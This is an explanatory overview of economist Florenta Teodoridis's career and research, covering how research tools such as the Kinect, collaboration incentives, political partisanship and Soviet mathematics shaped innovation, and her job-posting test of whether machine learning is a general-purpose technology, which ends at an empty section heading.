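# Florenta Teodoridis: career and research on innovation, research tools and artificial intelligence

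## Who is Florenta Teodoridis, and what does she study?

Florenta Teodoridis is an economist of innovation and a strategy scholar at the University of Southern California's Marshall School of Business. She studies how tools, expertise and collaboration shape what researchers produce, and how new technologies spread through the economy. Economists who write about AI cite her mainly for a 2023 paper with Avi Goldfarb and Bledi Taska on whether machine learning is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that lets those industries build their own innovations on it. By then she had spent about ten years on the related question of how researchers respond when a new tool makes part of their work easier.

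### The vocabulary of the field

The economics of innovation is the study of what determines how much and what kinds of new knowledge and technology people produce, and who benefits. A typical question is whether stronger patents lead drug companies to develop more medicines, and how patients and shareholders share the gains.

Economists in this field separate the rate of innovation (how much new knowledge people produce) from its direction (on which subjects). If a government pays for a thousand extra chemists, the rate should rise, whereas paying a thousand existing chemists to move from plastics to batteries changes the direction and may leave the rate unchanged. Direction is harder to measure because someone first has to decide which papers or patents belong to which subject. Teodoridis has also worked on that problem, in a 2022 working paper with Jino Lu and Jeffrey Furman on mapping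 fields of knowledge with machine learning.

A research technology is a tool for producing new knowledge, such as a microscope, a statistics package or a machine-learning model. A DNA sequencer, for example, does in hours what once took a laboratory months, so it affects which projects are worth starting and who is able to start them. Who is able to start them depends partly on whether a researcher is a specialist or a generalist. A mathematician who has published only on knot theory is a specialist, and one who has published on knots, probability and optimization is a generalist. Both terms describe a researcher's publication record, not their talent.

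In its faculty profile *Florenta Teodoridis*, USC Marshall Executive Education divides her research into two streams. The first is about how tools, breadth of expertise, collaboration and ideology influence the rate and direction of individual researchers' work. The second is about how technological advances affect business strategy, productivity and labor markets.

### From software to economics

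Teodoridis worked in software before moving to economics. She earned a degree in computer science and mathematics from the University of Bucharest in 1998, and between 2000 and 2009 she worked in Toronto for the polling company Ipsos-Reid, St. Elizabeth Health Care and the publisher Harlequin. She describes this work on her March 2022 CV as designing and managing data-driven applications for business decisions. She finished an MBA at York University's Schulich School of Business in 2008, while still at Harlequin, and earned a PhD in strategic management and economics from the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management in 2014.

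The USC Marshall School of Business hired her that year as an assistant professor and promoted her to associate professor in 2022. She has held the Jorge Paulo and Susanna Lemann Chair in Entrepreneurship since 2024. The school's profile, *Florenta Teodoridis*, lists both current titles, although some other web biographies still list her as an assistant professor.

In 2014, Teodoridis won the Steven Klepper Award for the best paper by a young scholar at DRUID, an international conference on innovation research. Her paper studied how research teams changed after Microsoft released the Kinect, a cheap motion sensor, and it is her only journal article without co-authors. Her MBA course, "Technology Strategy in the Age of AI", began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. She joined the editorial boards of *Management Science* and *Strategic Management Journal* in 2023.

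### The collaborators

Almost everything else is joint work. In her April 2025 CV, Teodoridis states that all authors contributed equally to every paper and that their names appear in alphabetical, reverse alphabetical or random order. Name order therefore doesn't show who did what, and the subjects, data and grants are more informative.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, is her most frequent coauthor. She and Goldfarb first published together in 2016, with Ajay Agrawal, also of Toronto, on the changing structure of scientific inquiry. The two later wrote about machine learning, AI in hospitals and quantum computing. Bledi Taska, who worked at Burning Glass Technologies, provided the data for the machine learning project. The company collects online job advertisements and codes them by industry and required skills, so researchers can trace which technologies employers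 want.

Teodoridis and Jeffrey Furman of Boston University held a National Science Foundation grant of about $500,000 from 2016 to 2020 to study how the cost of doing research affects the rate and direction of discovery. In their main joint article, from 2020, they follow the careers of computer scientists and electrical engineers after a tool automated some of their tasks. Teodoridis and Sandra Barbosu coauthored *Catalysts of Discovery* (2025), a book about how technologies shape science. They were already working on a taxonomy of research technologies in 2022.

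Michaël Bikard of INSEAD and Keyvan Vakili of London Business School study how scientists organize their work. With Teodoridis, they have written about academics who collaborate with industry, and about how specialist and generalist mathematicians fared after the fall of the Soviet Union. Bikard also brought a way to measure how much credit a scientist gets for a joint paper, which nobody can observe directly. He had developed it with Fiona Murray and Joshua Gans, using data on science and engineering faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

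### Credit as a reason to collaborate

In *Detrimental Collaborations in Creative Work* (2021), Vakili, Teodoridis and Bikard questioned whether citation counts show that collaboration improves research. Papers with several authors tend to collect more citations than papers with one, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that collaboration helps. But people choose their collaborations, and they may choose them for the credit.

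The argument depends on what the three call a collaboration credit premium. When two people write a paper, outsiders cannot see who contributed what, and each author's employer may give that author more than half the credit. Suppose two economists can either write one paper each or write both papers together. If they split the credit evenly, each gets credit for one paper either way. If each gets 79% of the credit for every joint paper, each gets credit for 1.58 papers, so both gain from collaborating even if the joint papers are a third weaker than the solo ones would have been.

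The authors estimated the 79% figure for a two-author paper by assuming that economists, on average, already collaborate as much as is good for their careers. If so, economists who collaborate more should gain no more credit per year than those who collaborate less. The authors tried different credit shares and chose the one at which collaboration and credit were no longer related.

Their sample came from a list of 21,905 people who earned doctorates at 12 leading American economics departments between 1990 and 2015. They kept the 1,164 who went into academia and followed them up to tenure, since credit matters most before that decision. In these data, too, economists who collaborated more had more citations. But promising ideas attract coauthors, so the correlation cannot show how collaboration affected the work.

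For that, Vakili and colleagues needed something that pushes economists toward or away from coauthorship and has no other route to the number of citations (an instrumental variable, in the language of statistics). They used surnames. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, and those with names late in the alphabet get less credit for joint work: about 68% of a paper's citations for names from N to Z, against 82% for A to M. The analysis then runs in two steps, both with controls for the year, the institution, past publications and other characteristics:

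- joint papers in a year = a + b × (surname's position in the alphabet) + controls
- ln(citations + 1) = c + d × (joint papers predicted by the first step) + controls

Economists whose surnames came later in the alphabet collaborated less. A surname one standard deviation later, about seven letters, was associated with roughly 10% fewer joint papers. The effect disappeared among tenured economists, as expected if the pursuit of credit caused it. In the second step, the correlation changed sign, and switching from a solo paper to a joint one because of the credit premium cut an economist's citations by 47%, or about seven a year from an average of 14.

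The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% loss to a 78% loss, and the estimated loss of 47% exceeds the break-even loss of about 37% in the example above. The estimate covers only collaborations that the premium brought about, so it is not evidence that coauthorship harms economics in general. It also assumes that surnames affect citations only through collaboration. Surnames early in the alphabet might also attract citations directly by being more visible, but that would push the estimate upward, so it could not explain a negative result. A more serious problem is that the authors compare economists who published the same number of papers in a year, and that number may depend on the surname. They acknowledge that this could bias the estimate but argue that leaving the control out would be worse.

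They also could not tell whether economists picked weaker projects to share or made good projects worse by sharing them. They acknowledge that economists may respond to incentives more than other people do. In *Detrimental Collaborations*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for managers, the three recommend particular attention to projects whose members report to different bosses, because each boss may credit one person with most of the result. The academic paper lists their names in random order.

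### The politics of inventors and patent examiners

Teodoridis has also studied party politics as a personal influence on innovation, with two colleagues at Marshall, Daniel Fehder and Joseph Raffiee. The three hold a $450,000 National Science Foundation grant for 2023 to 2026 to study whether political orientation affects the rate and direction of invention.

In *The partisanship of American inventors*, Fehder, Teodoridis and colleagues (2024) matched 251,511 people named on patents to voter registration records. Republicans were the largest group by a small margin. Tyler Cowen, in a newspaper column on the study, *Republicans are inventors, Democrats are innovators*, gives the 2020 shares as 37% Republican, 34% Democratic and 30% independent. The party mix among inventors had also shifted over time in ways that the wider population's had not. More important for the direction of innovation,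 an inventor's party was associated with inventions in two fields on which the parties disagree, guns and climate change.

This association could arise simply because Republicans and Democrats work for different employers, but later research makes that explanation less likely. In *Polarized Technologies*, Dossi and Morando (2026) found that Democrats were about a third more likely than Republicans to patent climate technology and about a third less likely to patent weapons. Neither inventive ability nor the sorting of inventors into different organizations and teams explained these gaps, which have widened over two decades.

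The other half of the project concerns the officials who decide what gets a patent. In *Partisan patent examiners*, Raffiee, Teodoridis and Fehder (2023) linked 6,926 examiners at the United States patent office to voter records and looked at their decisions from 2002 to 2012. The patent data and the voter file shared little beyond people's names, so the researchers used an algorithm that estimates the probability that two records belong to the same person. Many examiners' party affiliation was also uncertain because the office is headquartered in Virginia, where voters do not register by party. For such states, the data supplier predicts affiliation from primary ballots, turnout and consumer data.

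On average, conservative and liberal examiners granted patents at similar rates, took about as long, narrowed the claims about as much and drew similar numbers of internal appeals. The authors had expected any bias to show in software, where the law on what deserves a patent is vague and examiners have more discretion, but they found none there across all examiners. Among examiners who donate to political campaigns, however, conservatives were more likely than liberals to grant software patents, and granted them faster and with less narrowing. This group is small, since the authors could match only 324 examiners to donation records.

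A newer study suggests that vague areas of the law are not the only place to look for political bias among examiners. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined more than five million applications from 2001 to 2023 and found that Republican examiners rejected green technology patents 2 percentage points more often than independents did, an increase of 7.7% relative to the average rejection rate. Both this finding and the earlier result can be true, because green patents are a small part of all applications and a modest bias against them would barely change the average across all technologies. But the reassuring average of 2023 is not evidence that examiners are neutral on every subject.

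### Quantum computing

Her newest subject is quantum computing, which aims to use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems that ordinary computers can't. It appeals to an economist of innovation partly because the industry is still forming, so researchers can record early choices as people make them. By March 2022, Teodoridis was studying the technology's development with Goldfarb and Lu, who was then her doctoral student. That year she also received a $15,000 grant for research on the economics and management of quantum information science.

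By April 2025, she had three projects under way and had published no findings from them. She, Goldfarb and Lu are comparing how companies and universities innovate during an industry's incubation phase. She and Francesco Bova are studying whether investment in quantum computing also benefits classical computing, which would make the value of that investment depend less on whether quantum computers succeed. She and Goldfarb are writing a research agenda for the field.

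Since 2023, Teodoridis has co-organized an annual conference, The Economics of Quantum Information Technologies. She also advises start-ups as an economist in the Toronto and Montreal quantum stream of Creative Destruction Lab, a program for young science-based companies. She was a fellow there in 2013 and 2014, in the last year of her doctorate, and returned as a mentor in 2024.

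## What happens to researchers when a new tool takes over part of their work?

The effect of a new tool on research is hard to measure because researchers choose their tools. Those who adopt a new tool may already be more ambitious than those who don't, and companies tend to build tools for fields that are already growing. Teodoridis therefore studied a video game accessory whose arrival as a research tool was unexpected.

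### The Kinect as a natural experiment

Microsoft released the Kinect on November 4, 2010, as a $150 add-on for its Xbox 360 console. The device tracked players' movements in three dimensions, so they could play without a controller. As Furman and Teodoridis recount in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories* (2020), the electronics company Adafruit offered $1,000 that day for open-source software that would let other machines use the Kinect's data. Microsoft responded that it would work with law enforcement to prevent tampering, and Adafruit doubled the prize. Héctor Martín, a Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox, won it on November 11 with a Kinect he had bought that morning. Within ten days Microsoft had dropped its opposition.

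Before the Kinect, researchers who wanted a computer to follow movement had two poor options. They could film with ordinary cameras and write software to work out depth from flat images, which was slow and prone to errors. Or they could pay $10,000 to $20,000 for a 3D camera, which had low resolution, worked badly when the light changed and still needed custom code to clean up its data. The Kinect did most of this processing itself. It performed poorly in bright sunlight, but a novice could use its output.

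Economists call an event like the Kinect's release a natural experiment, because it changed researchers' circumstances at a known date and was outside their control. Computer vision researchers had not expected the Kinect, and Microsoft had not designed it for laboratories, so the researchers could not have been preparing for it in their earlier work.

### Who joins the team

In her prize-winning solo paper, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), Teodoridis compared research collaborations before and after the hack. The cheaper technology partly replaced motion-sensing specialists on research teams. It also brought in specialists from other areas, who collaborated with generalists. For example, a physiotherapist who wanted to measure how patients walk would have needed a computer vision expert before the Kinect. Afterwards, the physiotherapist could work with a generalist who knew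 some computing and some medicine and could run the device.

In *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, Nagle and Teodoridis (2020) studied how generalists responded to the same event. They compared researchers of similar ability who had no experience of motion sensing, and found that those with more diverse publication records were more successful at bringing the new technology into their work. In a magazine article for managers, *Don’t underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (2021), Teodoridis describes such researchers as three times as likely as specialists to use it, and recommends that companies hire generalists as well as subject experts. The evidence supports her view of who adopts a new tool, but it is less clear why they do. People who have published on many subjects may enjoy trying new things, in which case companies should look for curiosity more than a varied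 record.

### What happened to output and breadth

Furman and Teodoridis asked whether automating a research task would displace the researchers who had specialized in it. They thought it could if those researchers did nothing else. But academics do many things, from choosing problems to writing grant applications, and they have a lot of freedom to shift their time. Furman and Teodoridis therefore expected the Kinect to help motion-sensing experts, and to help newcomers more, since they had no expertise to lose.

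They used the publication database of the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, to compare the years 2007–2010 with 2011–2014. Their sample contained 12,549 within-area researchers, who had published on motion sensing before the Kinect appeared, and 9,590 outside-area researchers, who began only afterwards. Another 160,845 people had published on other subjects. They then matched each group with researchers who had similar output, numbers of coauthors and ranges of subjects before the Kinect, which reduced the final sample. They also matched the outside-area group on closeness to motion sensing. Someone who had written papers with a motion-sensing researcher counted as closer than someone who had only written with that researcher's coauthors.

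The main method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Output rose by 0.608 papers a year among outside-area researchers, from 1.068 to 1.676, and fell by 0.064 among their matched counterparts, from 1.086 to 1.022. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the Kinect, it added 0.672 papers a year to the outside-area researchers' output.

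The full model does the same with more controls:

ln(expected papers in a year) = β × (treated × after) + age + age² + person effect + year effect

Here "treated" is 1 for the affected researchers, "after" is 1 from 2011 on, and age is the number of years since a person's first paper. The person effect absorbs lasting differences between individuals, such as talent, and the year effect absorbs whatever changed for everyone. Because the model is in logarithms, β needs converting. For outside-area researchers it is 0.497, and exp(0.497) − 1 ≈ 0.64, or about two extra papers for every three. (The authors round the effect to 65% but describe it as three extra papers for every two, which would be 150% and must be a slip.)

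To measure breadth, Furman and Teodoridis used topic modeling, a machine-learning technique that finds groups of words that often appear together. They ran it on the abstracts of each year's papers, which produced about 50 topics covering computer science and engineering. The model assigned each abstract a probability of belonging to each topic. Unlike a fixed list of subjects, this method can detect new subjects as they emerge. The table gives the estimated changes after the Kinect's release, relative to matched researchers.

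| | Within-area | Outside-area | Outside-area, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9% | 65% | 36% |
| Papers weighted by citations | 9% | 71% | 39% |
| Topics, counting repeats | 8% | 65% | 36% |
| Distinct topics | 5% | 43% | 21% |
| New coauthors | 5% | 59% | 30% |

The experts, meaning those who had concentrated most on motion sensing before 2010, broadened their work more than other researchers in the area and did not lose out. One of them adapted computer vision methods to diagnosing malaria. The main sample includes only people who published both before and after the Kinect, so it would miss an expert who gave up research because of it, but the authors report that their results also hold for the full set of researchers.

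The topic counts are weaker evidence of breadth than they appear, because they rose roughly in step with the number of papers. Someone who writes 65% more papers on the same mix of subjects will also cover more topics. A third measure, based on the share of a person's work in each of 51 official IEEE categories, depends less directly on volume. It rose by 7% for within-area researchers and 32% for outside-area ones. This suggests that newcomers' work did become more varied, but by less than the 65% figure implies.

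### Did the Kinect cause the increase?

The 65% estimate has a selection problem that the 9% estimate doesn't. Within-area researchers qualified through papers they wrote before the Kinect, but outside-area researchers qualified by publishing on motion sensing afterwards, so those who wrote more papers had more chances to qualify. If each paper after 2010 had a 2% chance of involving motion sensing, someone who wrote two papers would have a 4% chance of qualifying, and someone who wrote ten would have an 18% chance. The group would then include many people whose output rose for other reasons, such as a new grant or a bigger laboratory.

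The authors respond that they matched people on their earlier records, found no difference in trend between the groups before 2010, and still found a 36% increase when they left out motion-sensing papers. The matching and the trends show that the groups looked alike before the Kinect, but the selection depends on what people did after it. Leaving out motion-sensing papers removes the extra work on the new subject, but a researcher with a new grant would write more on other subjects too. A safer approach would be to classify people by something fixed before November 2010 and count everyone in the group, whether or not they took up motion sensing.

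Other evidence suggests that the Kinect drew people into motion-sensing research. Among authors new to the IEEE database, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year stayed at about 1% from 2007 to 2010 and rose to 2.5% by 2014. So the direction of the outside-area result is plausible, but 65% probably overstates the tool's effect on a typical newcomer.

The Kinect's price also complicates the findings. It cost about a hundredth of what the older cameras did, so a poor laboratory could have gained from it without saving any coding time. In an earlier draft, Furman and Teodoridis framed the event as a fall in the cost of access to knowledge, but in the published article they argue that automation mattered more. Equipment was a small part of an established laboratory's budget, and both rich and less wealthy institutions produced more highly cited motion-sensing papers, so price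 is unlikely to explain the experts' gains. Furman and Teodoridis accept that a $10,000 device might have discouraged some experiments by newcomers. They also cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the publicity around it.

### New knowledge instead of a new tool

Teodoridis and her coauthors used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a second natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians were world leaders in some subfields, but their government had restricted travel and foreign publication, so the West suddenly gained access to much of their work around 1990. Teodoridis and her coauthors used this to test what economists call the burden of knowledge, the idea that the more there is to learn, the narrower each person's expertise has to be and the more people a project needs.

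Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that teams grew faster in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest. In the working-paper version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), they compared the three subfields with the largest Soviet contribution and the three with the smallest, leaving out papers by Soviet authors. Average team size rose from 1.34 to 1.78 authors in the Soviet-rich subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the others, and the estimated extra growth was 8%. Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialized, with the range of subjects per author falling by 7% relative to the others. But the fall was only 1% when the same individuals were followed over time, so most of the change came from different people entering or staying in those subfields.

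Another possible explanation is that Soviet emigrants made jobs scarcer, which pushed mathematicians to team up. To test this, the authors repeated the analysis with Japanese journals, since Japan received no notable inflow of Soviet mathematicians, and found a similar effect of about 7%. The main effect is sensitive to how subfields are classified. It falls to between 4% and 5% with broader definitions of a Soviet-rich subfield, and it is no longer statistically significant when the authors use the full ranking of 33 subfields instead of two groups.

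In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019), Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili asked who benefited from the new knowledge. They followed 6,358 mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. Specialists were those who had published in only one subfield before the collapse, and generalists were the most diversified tenth. The measure of diversification was:

diversification = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of a person's papers in each subfield)

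A mathematician with every paper in one subfield scores 0, and one who divides them equally between two scores 0.29.

In subfields that the collapse barely affected, specialists' output fell by 8% relative to generalists'. In the most affected subfields, where knowledge was moving fast, specialists' relative output did 37% better than that, a gain of about 26% over generalists (0.92 × 1.37 ≈ 1.26). When papers are weighted by citations, the 8% fall becomes 22% and the 37% difference becomes 83%.

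Most of this shift came from generalists falling behind. Their output in the fast-moving subfields dropped by 23% compared with generalists elsewhere, while specialists' output rose by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. With citations taken into account, specialists' gain was 16% and statistically significant. Specialists also became more popular as collaborators in these subfields, which fits the authors' view that generalists lost partly because they competed with specialists for coauthors and attention.

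### From the Kinect to AI

Generalists gained from the Kinect but lost ground after the Soviet collapse. This is probably because the Kinect had expertise built into it, so its users needed less of their own. Soviet mathematics came as papers, which readers needed deep knowledge to use.

The expertise built into a tool is one of five attributes that *A Conceptual Framework to Advance Insights of the Roles of Expertise* (Barbosu and Teodoridis, 2025) uses to compare research technologies. The chapter is part of their book *Catalysts of Discovery* (2025), which also covers AI and quantum computing. To illustrate the five attributes, the table below applies them to the Kinect and a current AI model. This comparison is not from the book.

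| Attribute | Kinect | Current AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded knowledge | One narrow specialty: detecting depth and movement | Written knowledge from nearly every field, with skill in code and mathematics |
| Help with collaboration | Let specialists from other areas join motion-sensing projects | Can explain one field to experts in another, but may also take the place of a coauthor |
| Effect on effort | Removed much of the custom coding | Can do many steps of a project, though someone has to check the results |
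| Ease of use | A novice could use the output | Takes requests in plain language, but a novice may miss its errors |
| Cost | $150, paid once | Little for a conversation, much more for long projects |

The Kinect results may not apply to AI, for two reasons. Motion-sensing experts did well because they had plenty of other work to move to. An AI model that can write code, analyze data and draft papers leaves experts fewer other tasks to move to, so the 9% gain is a poor guide to how they will fare. AI may also speed up discovery in a field. Its built-in expertise should favor generalists, as the Kinect did, but faster discovery should favor specialists, as it did in the areas of mathematics where Soviet researchers were strong. Neither set of studies shows which effect would be larger.

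*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Hao and coauthors, provides direct evidence on AI in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive nearly five times as many citations and become team leaders 1.37 years earlier, but science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of subjects. Hao and coauthors acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. The individual gains raise the same doubt as the outside-area results, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. The study also misses AI use that papers don't mention.

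This narrowing is compatible with the Kinect study, in which researchers covered more topics, because individual researchers can broaden their work while their field narrows. Suppose ten researchers each study a different topic, and a new tool then allows each of them to cover three. If they all choose the same three, each researcher covers more topics than before, but the field has gone from ten topics to three.

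Furman and Teodoridis suggest that automating tools could help counter economic incentives that leave research too uniform. But their main estimates concern individuals, and if thousands of people added motion sensing to their work, engineering research as a whole could become more concentrated. They had already sorted every paper in the database into topics, so they could check this by comparing how evenly the papers were spread across topics before and after 2010.

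## How did she and her coauthors test whether machine learning is a general-purpose technology?

A general-purpose technology changes most of the economy, not just one area of engineering as the Kinect did. Timothy Bresnahan, who introduced the theory with Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, set out three criteria for such a technology in 2010: wide use, ongoing improvement, and innovation in the industries that use it, called application sectors.

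Electricity meets all three. At first, cities used it mainly for street lights and street railways. Over time, engineers found better ways to generate it, manufacturers built washing machines and refrigerators that ran on it, and factory owners reorganized production around it. Most of the gain in productivity came from these later innovations.

A general-purpose technology raises productivity repeatedly, whereas a typical invention raises it once and the benefit levels off when everyone who can use it has adopted it. The gains recur because innovation in the industry that produces the technology encourages innovation in the industries that use it, and vice versa. For example, a reliable power supply makes it worthwhile to design a refrigerator, and households with refrigerators buy more electricity, which makes it worthwhile to build better power stations. The gains come late because the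 industries that use the technology first have to invent and pay for new applications, and often reorganize as well.

This delay makes such technologies hard to recognize early. Most earlier attempts relied on patent citations, on the assumption that inventors in many fields will cite a patent that covers something general. But citations take about a decade to accumulate in useful numbers, and one study of electricity counted citations made between 1976 and 2002 to patents from the 1920s. Patent data also leave out companies that use a technology without inventing anything. And some technologies, such as AI, don't match any single patent class because their patents are spread across many.

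Companies would like to know sooner whether a technology is general-purpose. If it is, a company may gain from working on it with universities and even competitors, because the benefits also depend on other people's innovations. Otherwise, that openness could give away an advantage.

### From job advertisements to four measures

In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (2022, published in *Research Policy* in 2023), Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis looked in job-posting data for an earlier signal than patents. Companies have to hire people before those people can invent anything, and the patent office then takes about three years to grant a patent.

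Teodoridis and her coauthors used data on 202 million US job postings from January 2010 to October 2019, which Burning Glass collected from more than 40,000 online job boards. They drew candidate technologies from the "hype cycle", a list of emerging technologies that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. They kept the 21 that Burning Glass also coded as skills, including blockchain, quantum computing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They excluded mobile phones and drones because these were too broad to match a specific skill.

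A posting counted as research if it asked for at least one skill in research methodology or in laboratory, medical or clinical research. About 4.3 million postings did, or 2% of the total. The authors then matched four measures to Bresnahan's criteria:

- Wide use: how evenly the technology's postings are spread across industries.
- Ongoing improvement: the number of research postings that mention the technology, and their share of all its postings.
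- Innovation in application sectors: how evenly those research postings are spread across industries.

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. It is 0 when every industry has the same share and approaches 1 when a single industry out of many has everything. One way to calculate it is:

Gini = average gap between two industries' shares ÷ (2 × average share)

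Suppose four industries have 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a technology's postings. The six pairs of industries differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 points, a total of 100 points. The formula counts each pair twice and also compares each industry with itself, so the average gap is 200 ÷ 16 = 12.5 points. Dividing this by twice the average share of 25% gives a Gini coefficient of 12.5 ÷ 50 = 0.25, and a lower value means wider use.

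### What the postings showed

Six of the 21 technologies overlapped heavily, so Teodoridis and her coauthors kept only machine learning from that group in their main ranking, which left 16. The table shows the four strongest candidates in 2019, with each one's rank among the 16 in brackets.

| | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
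| Machine learning | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |

Only machine learning ranked near the top on every measure. Postings that mentioned it rose from 7,255 in 2010 to 152,002 in 2019. The Gini coefficient for its research postings fell from 0.86 to 0.60, so research jobs using it had spread well beyond a few industries. The share of machine learning postings that were for research jobs fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%, although it might be expected to fall further as ordinary businesses adopt a technology.

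Most other candidates did well on one criterion and badly on another. Research jobs made up 71% of CRISPR's job postings, the highest share of any candidate, but CRISPR ranked 15th for how widely it was used. The authors concluded that blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and the internet of things were unlikely to be general-purpose technologies in their current form, although other researchers had suggested that each of them was one.

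Teodoridis and her coauthors credit a cluster of six data technologies rather than machine learning alone: machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing. In 2019, 45% of machine-learning job postings also mentioned data science, and 54% of natural language processing postings also mentioned machine learning. They could not tell from the postings alone whether these were different names for the same tools, whether newer tools were replacing older ones, or whether people used the tools together.

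The results for the other five technologies support this caution. Data science did better than machine learning on all four measures, with 26,527 research postings and a research Gini of 0.55. Among all 21 technologies, machine learning falls to 9th, 2nd, 6th and 4th on these measures. Teodoridis and her coauthors put machine learning in the title because other economists had already proposed it as a general-purpose technology, but their data support the case for data science at least as strongly.

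### Does the method give early warning?

To test their measures, the authors compared them with a method based on patents but not on citations, which Sergio Petralia had published in 2020. They asked whether job postings predicted patents five years later better than earlier patents alone did:

ln(expected patents in a year) = a × (posting measure five years earlier) + b × (patents five years earlier) + year effect

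All four measures predicted the number of patents. Among technologies that started with the same number of patents, those with a research Gini 0.1 lower had about 29% more patents five years later. A general-purpose technology should also spread across many kinds of invention, but the evidence for this was weaker. Only the research Gini significantly predicted the number of patent classes, and a Gini 0.1 lower was associated with about 2% more classes. This result was not significant with a six-year gap.

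The test also covers only 20 technologies, using patents from 2015 to 2019. Because the authors grouped their standard errors by year, the significance tests rest on five groups, too few to be reliable.

A high share of research jobs, one of the four measures, counts as a good sign in the ranking, but technologies with a higher share unexpectedly went on to have fewer patents. Machine learning's lead depends on this measure. The authors don't add up the ranks, but the totals across all four measures would be 11 for machine learning and 20 for cloud computing, where lower is better. Without the research share, both would total 7.

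Teodoridis and her coauthors acknowledge that in 2010 their method would have missed machine learning, which was not yet in wide use. They attribute this to timing, since the commercial promise of deep learning became clear only in 2012, when a deep-learning system won an image-recognition competition called ImageNet. Of the 14 technologies with any postings in 2010, machine learning ranked seventh for wide use but already third on each of the three research measures. A company using the method that year would have picked telecommunications instead.

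Several economists had already called machine learning a likely general-purpose technology by 2019, when the method did favor it. So the method was earlier than patent citations but later than expert opinion. Its main contribution was to check that opinion against all three criteria and to apply the same check to technologies such as blockchain.

### The limits of job postings

The method only ranks technologies relative to one another. Nobody knows what score a technology needs to be general-purpose, and the data don't include the early years of any technology that clearly became general-purpose. The closest comparison is with telecommunications, which other researchers had identified as general-purpose, but it was a more mature technology. Taska wrote in a 2023 newsletter, *What Job Postings Tell Us About AI's Future*, that the paper had found AI jobs following a pattern similar to past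 internet jobs. The paper contains no such comparison, and it lists the internet among the technologies that had spread too widely by 2010 for its data to capture.

A job posting also doesn't show that anyone was hired, and a company may list a skill mainly to signal that it intends to use a technology. Researchers may use a technology without improving it, as many do with microscopes. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treat a large number of research postings as necessary for ongoing improvement but not as proof of it.

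The research category is loose. The authors defined it by skills partly to exclude market research, but their example of a research job in virtual reality is a vice president position at the consumer-finance company Synchrony Financial that lists focus groups and consumer segmentation among its skills. Errors like this would not affect the ranking if they were equally common for every technology, but they could make a technology popular with marketing departments rank too high.

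### What later research has added

The data end three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the paper does not directly test generative AI. Other researchers have adapted its approach. In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025), Gulati and colleagues identify adopters by words such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineer" in job postings, citing the paper as a model for this method, and compare the results with worker surveys. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses postings from Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass, and finds that industries with more mentions of generative AI in postings also have more in companies' earnings calls.

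These checks support using postings to compare industries or occupations, but they don't show that postings capture the full extent of AI use. *AI Adoption Is Accelerating but Still Concentrated Among the Largest Firms* (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026) reports that the share of firms with at least one posting that mentioned AI rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% at the end of 2025. Around that time, 18% of US firms were using AI in at least one business function, according to Census Bureau survey results in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The two sources cover different sets of firms, but the gap makes sense because existing staff can start using a chatbot without their employer hiring anyone, and a company that buys AI from a supplier may not need AI skills at all. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026), Babina argues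 that datasets on AI can lead to different conclusions because some measure invention while others measure use, and some capture in-house skills while others capture outsourcing.

#### Wide use

AI use has grown quickly but remains uneven. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's regular business survey rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services, and the share rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. At least part of the jump from 10% to 17% reflects the new wording.

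Large firms use AI much more than smaller ones. Simon Willison's chart of the same survey, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), shows that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use it. Other surveys give much higher totals. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia were using AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, attribute such differences more to survey design than to economics.

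Job postings show the same unevenness across industries. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites Lightcast data showing that 31% of information-sector postings mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with 7% across all sectors. AI had also reached industries far from software before ChatGPT. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants reported some AI use as of 2021, though most of that use was not intensive.

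#### Ongoing improvement

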